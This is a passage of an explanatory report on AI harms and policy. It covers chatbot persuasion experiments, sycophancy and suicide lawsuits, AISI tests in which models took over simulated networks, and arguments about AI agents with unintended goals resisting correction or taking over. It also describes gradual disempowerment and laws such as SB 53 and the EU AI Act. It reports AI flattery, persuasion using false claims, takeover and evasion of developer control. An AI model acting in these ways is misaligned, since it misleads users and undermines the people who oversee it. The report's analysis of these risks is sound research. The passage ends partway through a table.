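Wikipedia has lost some readers since Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced the summaries. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% more than traffic to the German and French versions, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of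 English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and many searches produced no summary, so the fall was probably larger among people who saw one.

It is not clear that Wikipedia's loss of readers has led to a loss of editors. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia and found little evidence that generative AI had changed the long-term trends. A shrinking group of editors was doing more of the work of running the site, but this had started long before ChatGPT. The data end in July 2025, however, and if some readers become editors only after years of using the site, a fall in readership could take years to affect editing.

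More capable models could answer more of the hard questions that people still post, so this effect may grow as models improve. It also depends on where companies put the answers and which sources they link to. Ibrahim and Zaki, as well as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, cite another study, which found that Google's summaries increased comments in Reddit communities by 12%, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. If Wikipedia stopped being reliable, an institution that others depend on would have failed. So far there is evidence only of fewer visits, which is a much smaller harm.

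### Political persuasion

A chatbot could also do harm by changing what people believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for.

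In one experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Additional shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
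| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, in openly available models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The first figure is a trend across models of different sizes. Among models that companies had trained further using their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The newer GPT-4o differed from the older one mainly in this further training.

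For the third change, a second model predicted how much each possible reply would shift the user's opinion, and the chatbot gave the reply predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group that wants to influence people therefore doesn't need one of the largest models. But this small model can still discuss hundreds of political issues, so it is far more capable than a benefit formula or a risk score.

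A chatbot that selects replies to change someone's mind has a goal, as a recommendation feed does. Someone who counts any goal-directed choice as agency could therefore say that this experiment supports the agent view. But the experiment still shows that a system can influence people without tools, long-term plans or the ability to carry out its own decisions.

The persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. Another model, told to make things up, made more false claims but did not persuade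 more people.

The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods could shift opinions by 15.9 points. That is a large effect for a single conversation, but the participants were paid, and it isn't clear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. If 1% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points, and 40% of the effect lasts until the election, the average shift across all voters is 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 points. Some of that shift will cancel out if opponents use chatbots too.

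Experience also gives some reason to doubt the worst predictions. In a 2025 post, Farrell mentions Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's argument that the democratic disasters many people expected from AI have not happened. This is good evidence against the idea that convincing AI-generated falsehoods would quickly overwhelm elections. It is weaker evidence against a small influence on many voters, which could change a close result without looking like a disaster. It also cannot show what will happen as more people use chatbots for political advice.

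The danger would be greater if people already used the chatbot for other things. Suppose half of all voters consult the same one, and its owner trains it to favour a party whenever politics comes up. With the same effect per conversation, the average shift is 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2 points, although a shift in agreement with a statement isn't the same as a change in votes. This example involves 50 times as many people as the previous one, but the model is no better, so most of the risk comes from the number of users and how the owner chooses to train the chatbot.

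### Excessive agreement and people in crisis

Some people talk to chatbots about despair, delusions or thoughts of suicide, and a chatbot that agrees too readily may make these worse. Training on human ratings can make a chatbot too agreeable. Suppose a user describes a quarrel, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that takes the user's side, while 40% prefer one that suggests apologizing. A model trained to get the highest rating will learn to take the user's side every time.

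In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Restoring the previous version removed much of the problem without making the model less capable, so in this case the behaviour depended on a choice about training.

People tend to see a mind behind fluent language, which may make a chatbot's agreement more powerful. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They argue that people may respond to a chatbot as they would to a friend or a trusted expert even when they know it is a computer program. Their review sorts 21 concerns into five groups, including emotional risks and risks to people's ability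 to make their own decisions. The list helps identify what to look for, but it doesn't show how often any of these concerns leads to harm.

The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial established whether its chatbot had caused the death. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help.

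Conversation records in such cases can show what a chatbot wrote to someone in danger, but not what would have happened without it. The number of cases is also a poor guide to the chatbot's effect, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who die by suicide whether it raises or lowers the risk. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide each year without it, or 50,000 people. Raising the risk by 2% would cause another 1,000 deaths a year, while lowering it by 2%, perhaps because some people talk to the chatbot when they would have talked to nobody, would prevent 1,000. In both cases, tens of thousands of users would still die, and some of their families would find distressing conversations.

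A harm of that size would be serious even though the chatbot took no action and added only a tiny risk for each user. It could also fall mostly on the people least able to judge what they read. The main protection against a chatbot that only answers is that people can ignore it, and this protection is weak for someone who is very young, isolated or losing touch with reality.

More capable models could recognise a crisis sooner, but they could also be more convincing when they are wrong. Companies are best placed to find out which effect is larger, because they can compare people who receive different versions of the same chatbot. Deaths are too rare for most such comparisons to detect a difference, so researchers would have to measure more common outcomes, such as whether people in distress contact a friend or a doctor afterwards.

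## Which catastrophes need strong or agentic AI

A chatbot could cause many deaths without disrupting the society around its users. Harm at the upper levels of the scale would disrupt that society. Those levels are catastrophe and, above it, extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has shown that an AI system caused harm that large, so the evidence comes from near misses, tests and arguments. Some routes to catastrophe would need only a crude program that people had put in charge of something destructive. Others would need AI that can do most human work or is more capable than people.

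### Crude systems with great authority

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the alarm. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass any warning up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, but he decided to wait. Physics Today recounts that he did so mainly because he thought a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and nothing unusual showed up on ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later.

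Petrov's alarm came at a dangerous time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. A secret US review obtained by the National Security Archive (2015) concluded that a NATO exercise in the same year as the alarm may have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The review suggests that Soviet leaders might have believed a false warning, although the exercise had nothing to do with Petrov's alarm.

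Oko contained no AI and had one narrow task, so a system needs very little capability to begin a chain of events that could end in nuclear war. But it could not launch missiles. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every five years, duty officers pass on one in ten, and leaders respond to one in twenty of those by launching missiles. False alarms would then start a war about once every 1,000 years. If a government connected the same system directly to its missiles, the first false alarm would start a war, after five years on average.

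The 1983 Soviet false alarm is good evidence that a weak system could set off a catastrophe if people gave it control of nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence that people would give it that control, since the Soviet armed forces had people assess the satellite warnings before any launch. A more capable warning system might also have been safer, because it could have told sunlight from a missile launch.

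In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a simple program did have the authority to act. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes how a mutual fund company used the program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Prices were already swinging sharply and buyers were becoming scarce. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

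High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the first program sell faster. If 20,000 contracts are traded in one minute, for example, the first program sells 1,800 in the next. If the high-frequency programs then trade contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the first program sells 5,400, even though no new investor wants to buy.

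The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company that used the selling algorithm could instead have sold its futures contracts as a block, given the job to a broker or had a person manage the sale.

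The crash shows that weak programs can disrupt a major market faster than people can react. It doesn't show that they could cause a lasting collapse, because prices recovered and exchanges can halt trading or cancel trades. A crude system is most dangerous when people let it do something they can't undo, such as launch a missile.

### Attacks on computer networks

Serious cyberattacks don't require AI. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The worm did little except copy itself and lock people's files, but it spread using a leaked tool that the US National Security Agency had developed. Skilled people had already done the difficult part, finding a software flaw and working out how to exploit it. Strong AI could make that skill widely available at low cost.

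The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this skill by having models attack simulated company networks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In December 2026, AISI published results from tests on a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Given only an objective, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools.

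Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 out of 12. A model that succeeds only about 80% of the time could still complete all 12, but the results leave little doubt that the newer models can complete a simulation the older model could not. Strong capability made the difference against a well-defended target like this one.

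The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users, and nobody was watching it for intruders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

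Low cost could make up for a low success rate, however. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If real defences cut the success rate to one in 100 and each attempt still cost $168, a successful break-in would cost an attacker $16,800 on average, which many criminal groups could afford. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury have jointly said that the most advanced models' cyber abilities exceed a skilled practitioner's and threaten financial stability in the wrong hands.

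Real attacks have so far been less sophisticated than the test. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving them abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. In November, an attack that appeared to involve AI tools disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, but benefit and pension payments continued.

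An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack without having any aims that conflict with its user's. The Astra models worked alone for many hours, but the testers had set the goal, as a criminal group or an army would in a real attack. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber risk likewise includes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. People could also carry out an attack themselves using a chatbot's advice, though more slowly.

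AISI's test ended once a model had gained administrative control. For a break-in to become a catastrophe, attackers would have to use that control to stop a service that many lives depend on, such as electricity or clean water, and prevent engineers from restoring it. The evidence that AI can break into networks is now much stronger than the evidence that it could help attackers cause a lasting outage.

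### Biological weapons

An AI system could contribute to a biological attack without acting by itself, because a person could carry out the attack. Most would-be attackers lack the knowledge and practical skill, and only a capable model could provide much of either.

Very few people want to commit such an attack, so the danger depends heavily on how many people are able to. Suppose one person in a million would attempt one. If 10,000 people have the necessary skills, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.01. If AI gave those skills to 10 million people, the expected number would be 10, even if people were no more violent.

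It is hard to tell how close current models are to providing such help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including chemistry and biology. The UK government says the results show what systems can do in controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a novice could succeed.

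A biological attack also takes more than knowledge. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. Testing a model's written answers can't show whether people could carry out its advice in a laboratory.

### Takeover by AI agents

A takeover would require both strong capability and agency, since the argument for expecting one assumes agents that are more capable than people, have goals their developers did not intend, and can resist correction. The AI Futures Project expects this capability to come from AI systems improving AI systems. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group predicts that this loop will begin within two to ten years and continually speed up.

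The group thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces are the kinds of user that matter most. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. On this account, an AI system might gain influence because officials rely on its advice, long before anyone gives it formal powers.

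The group also doubts that alarming failures will make people more careful. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abusive messages for hours. Its developer briefly took it down, and when it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. But this example, like the doctors' use of ChatGPT, only shows that people consult AI, which doesn't mean they would let it act.

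AISI's cyber results make it more plausible that an agent could gain access nobody had granted it. But the Astra models broke in because the testers told them to, so the results are not evidence about whether agents would choose to do so themselves.

### Accumulating harm

A catastrophe might also develop slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls takeover a "decisive" risk because it would be an abrupt, large-scale event. She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change is similar, since each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

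Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to explain how harm builds up. A fault in one AI system produces bad data, and other systems that use the data make further errors. Some of those errors return to the first system and make its output worse. People can contain the damage for a while, but past a threshold, a small disturbance can bring down the whole network.

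Harms accumulate when people repair the damage more slowly than it occurs. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, loses 3 a year to AI harms and restores 2. After 60 years it has 40 left, and a shock that removes 50, which it could have survived at the start, destroys it. If people restore 3 units a year instead, resilience stays at 100 despite the same yearly harms, and the society survives the shock.

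Kasirzadeh's definition doesn't require strong AI. In principle, enough unjust benefit systems, biased hiring tools and divisive feeds could weaken a society in this way. But the scenario she uses to illustrate it, set in 2040, is a poor test of whether weak systems would be enough, because it contains very capable ones. AI tailors propaganda to each person, helps terrorists develop pathogens and has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The final shock is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which leads to economic collapse, unrest and wars.

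Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how fast a local crisis can become global. But the same connections can also help with recovery. Researchers and manufacturers in several countries developed and supplied vaccines within about a year, and the pandemic did not cause a global collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to test her hypothesis with simulations and find warning signs that a threshold is near.

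### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route, which needs no final shock. They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. AI could remove this dependence in the following way:

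1. Companies replace workers with AI that costs less, never rests and is easy to copy. Those that keep human workers lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so households have less to spend compared with companies and the owners of AI. Producers have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from workers, which weakens their incentive to educate citizens or listen to them.
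4. Governments also automate the police, the army and the civil service. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and the fear that they might refuse restrains rulers. Automated forces could remove that restraint.
5. AI produces and selects more of what people read, watch and believe. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers also lost the people who spread it. AI could keep spreading such an ideology.
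6. Each of these changes reinforces the others. For example, AI companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them to grow further.

People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. If AI makes the economy ten times as large and the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 100 units. They can buy more than before, but their spending directs 10% of production instead of 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies and systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford to live.

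The main historical evidence concerns countries that live on oil revenue. Their governments need little tax from citizens and often give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the shift to oil revenue. The claim that AI will lower wages is also still a prediction. In the figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, workers' share of US output has stayed at about 60% for more than a century, despite electricity and computers.

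In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that no AI system has to plot against anyone for the catastrophe they describe, and each one could do exactly what its user asked. But the systems would have to replace people in nearly every kind of work, including decisions that managers and officials now make. A calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, so it made workers more useful. The paper therefore does not support the claim that weak systems can cause a catastrophe. The systems would also need some agency, since an AI that replaces an office worker has to carry out long tasks by itself.

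*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI dangers by their causes, groups Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and gradual disempowerment under "gradual loss of control" and describes the competency involved as variable. That description fits Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but the grouping makes it easy to overlook that gradual disempowerment can't go far until AI is competent enough to replace most workers.

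### Would people react in time?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People who see their society getting worse tend to organise. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Many workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička doubts that AI would disempower people everywhere in the same way.

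In the resilience example, this means that people repair more when they notice more damage. If losses rise from 3 units a year to 5 and repairs rise from 2 to 5, the decline stops. This is a strong objection to a scenario in which people don't respond more as harm grows.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate a similar objection and reply that people could lose the means to resist. The Hollywood writers could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts. A studio that could get equally good scripts from AI would lose little from a strike. Voters could demand strict limits on AI, but their country might then fall behind its rivals. They could ask the government to share out the profits from AI, but they would then depend on the government for their income. The early stages might also look like success. In a simplified model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads,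 then collapse shortly before it is complete.

This reply is most convincing for the later stages. At first, people still have wages and votes and can strike, so the outcome depends on whether they use this leverage before AI makes it less effective. Nineteenth-century machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, but later industrial workers won unions, factory laws and the vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these workers succeeded because employers and governments still needed them.

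Jedlička thinks AI could divide society into groups that depend on it and groups that it has displaced, and that conflict between them could cause great upheaval. A widespread belief that strong AI was coming might be enough to start this, even if the belief was wrong, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

### Requirements and evidence compared

The table's authority column excludes power that a system or an attacker takes. The last column covers the evidence that each route could lead all the way to catastrophe. For every route, this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the early steps.

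| Route | Capability needed | Agency needed | Authority needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear war after a false alarm** | Low | None | Very high: control of weapons, or leaders who act on the alarm | Moderate: a serious false alarm occurred in 1983, but a person stopped it |
| **Financial collapse caused by trading programs** | Low | Little | High: permission to trade without a price limit | Weak: the 2010 crash was severe but brief |
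| **Cyberattack on essential services** | High for well-defended targets | Useful, with goals set by the attacker | Little, because attackers break in | Moderate: strong test results, but no catastrophe from an AI-assisted attack |
| **Biological attack** | High, at least in biology | None, because a person can act | None | Uncertain: companies could not rule out meaningful help to novices |
| **Takeover by AI agents** | Very high | High, with unintended goals | Some at first, after which agents might take more | Weak: arguments, and tests of separate steps |
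| **Accumulating harm** | Varies; high in Kasirzadeh's scenario | Varies | High, spread across many systems | Weak: good evidence of individual harms, little that they add up to collapse |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | High enough to replace most human work | Enough to do jobs alone, without plotting | Very high, across the economy and government | Weak: historical comparisons and economic reasoning |

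## What each view implies for law and public attention

Lawmakers who worry about both takeover by AI agents and unjust benefit formulas have to decide what should trigger a legal duty. Some recent laws apply to a model based on the computing power used to train it, which fits the concern about highly capable AI. Others apply to a system based on what people use it for, which fits the view that the danger comes from deployment.

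### Rules triggered by the model

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and other later training (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

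A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is below California's threshold but above the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A model a quarter of the size, trained on the same text, would fall below both thresholds.

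SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

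"Catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that only answers questions could meet this definition by helping with a weapon. But the definition excludes accumulating harm and gradual disempowerment because it requires a single incident.

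New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies must document their models, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, and can consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

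Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. In the persuasion experiments, a model small enough to run on a laptop could be as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then require another law.

### Rules triggered by the use

The EU's AI Act also lists high-risk uses, including school admissions, managing workers and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the list covers systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Such systems need safeguards to ensure they are accurate and don't discriminate.

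Whether a system is high-risk depends on the task it performs, not on whether it is more like a library or an agent. In examples from the European Commission, a chatbot that tells an official an applicant's age is exempt from the duties for high-risk systems because it does a narrow procedural task. A chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about whether that applicant qualifies is not exempt, even though the same language model could do both jobs.

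The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) gives 27 July as the date of its entry into force. For the listed uses, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

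| Law | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Being a general-purpose model; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| EU duties for listed high-risk uses | Intended use, such as deciding on benefits | Apply from 2 December 2027 |

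### Robodebt under both kinds of rule

None of the rules for large models would have covered Robodebt, which involved no trained model. But the EU's list of high-risk uses seems to describe it exactly. The Commission's draft guidelines mention checks made after a person has received a benefit that may require them to repay some of it.

But the high-risk duties apply only to an "AI system", which must infer how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude programs that only carry out fixed rules written by people. They also exclude some very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow. Robodebt divided a person's income among fortnights, which is no more complicated, so the duties would probably not have applied to it.

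The European Commission's guidelines on AI systems are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The boundary of what counts as AI is also hard to draw, because the guidelines include early medical expert systems even though people wrote the knowledge and rules those systems reasoned from. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the guidelines' examples.

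A dispute about regression could affect far more systems. The guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression, which produces a probability. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the Act still covers regression when an authority uses it to decide who can receive benefits. Regression is the usual method in the prediction systems that Narayanan and Kapoor collected, so a broad exclusion would leave out many weak systems that already affect people's lives.

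The Dutch risk score is more likely to be covered, because the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that flags benefit applications for investigation, even when an official then decides whether there was fraud.

The high-risk duties might not have stopped Robodebt even if they had covered it, because Australian officials went ahead with averaging despite several warnings. A duty to test for accuracy helps only if someone outside the department can see the results and halt the scheme. A simpler protection would be an enforceable rule that no authority may claim a debt without proper evidence, whether a clerk, a formula or a language model calculated it.

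### A coding agent under both kinds of rule

Suppose a large company sells a coding agent that runs on its own frontier model. SB 53 would require the company to publish its safety plan and a report on the model. But MultiState (2025) notes that the law regulates model developers rather than the businesses that use the models, so a hospital could give the agent access to its patient records without taking on any duty under SB 53.

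The law also requires little reporting of near misses. If the agent deleted the hospital's appointment records and caused $20 million in losses but no injuries, the developer would not normally have to report it. The Claude model's break-ins to three organisations' systems during tests probably would not have required a report either, provided nobody was hurt. An incident without injuries or catastrophic harm must be reported only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

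The EU's high-risk rules might not cover the agent. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the company marketed the agent for choosing job applicants, the rules would cover it. The company couldn't avoid them by dividing the agent into separate components or adding a human reviewer, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It also couldn't avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service while advertising the product for those uses.

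These safeguards work best for a product with a fixed purpose, but a general agent gets a new purpose with each task. For example, an official could ask a coding agent to write another Robodebt formula. The agent's sellers might not have intended this use, and the formula itself might be too simple to count as AI.

Rules about use can also miss indirect harm. In one of the Commission's examples, energy traders rely on an AI system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. A faulty forecast could mislead them and make the grid less stable, but the Commission does not consider the system high-risk because its link to the harm is indirect. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

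Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would necessarily cover a crude program in charge of nuclear weapons. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the US federal government. Arms control and military rules would have to deal with that danger.

### The costs of classifying a system wrongly

People who treat an agent as a library may give it access they would never give a new employee. Suppose a company connects a coding agent to its live customer database because its managers think of the agent as a reference work that writes code. They could instead give it a copy of the database, limit its permissions and keep a record of its actions. If these precautions cost $10,000 a year and an accident would cost $2 million, they are worth the money if they lower the yearly chance of an accident by more than half a percentage point. The managers can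 make this calculation without knowing whether the agent has beliefs or intentions.

If AI is a cultural technology, like a library, treating it as an agent can make people trust it too much. Freire and colleagues warn that users may give a chatbot unwarranted authority, emotional importance or moral standing. Organisations may overstate its independence and so hide the human decisions behind it. An agency that says "the AI refused your claim", for example, leaves out the officials who chose the system and allowed its answer to take effect.

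A government could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Farrell and Shalizi write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that claims about artificial general intelligence seem to have been one influence on the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. If officials dismiss experienced staff because they believe a machine will soon do the work, the government may lose knowledge that is hard to replace. But the administration had other reasons for wanting a smaller government, and Farrell and Shalizi don't estimate how much these claims mattered.

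People can often guard against both mistakes at once. A hospital can restrict what a model can change and also refuse to treat its answers as a doctor's judgement. The choice is harder when a precaution against one danger increases another. Allowing only a few companies to release the most capable models might keep dangerous tools from attackers. It would also make more organisations depend on the same suppliers, which increases the risk of correlated errors and gives those suppliers more power. Someone who expects AI agents to seize control may be more willing to accept that tradeoff than someone who sees models as libraries.

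### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harm?

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial as part of a wider backlash against warnings of extinction. A House of Lords committee thought such fears were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

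Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does by making it sound more powerful and so attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success increased both investment and fear. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

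Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk change what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

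In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts that their ratings of immediate harms would fall. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
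| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

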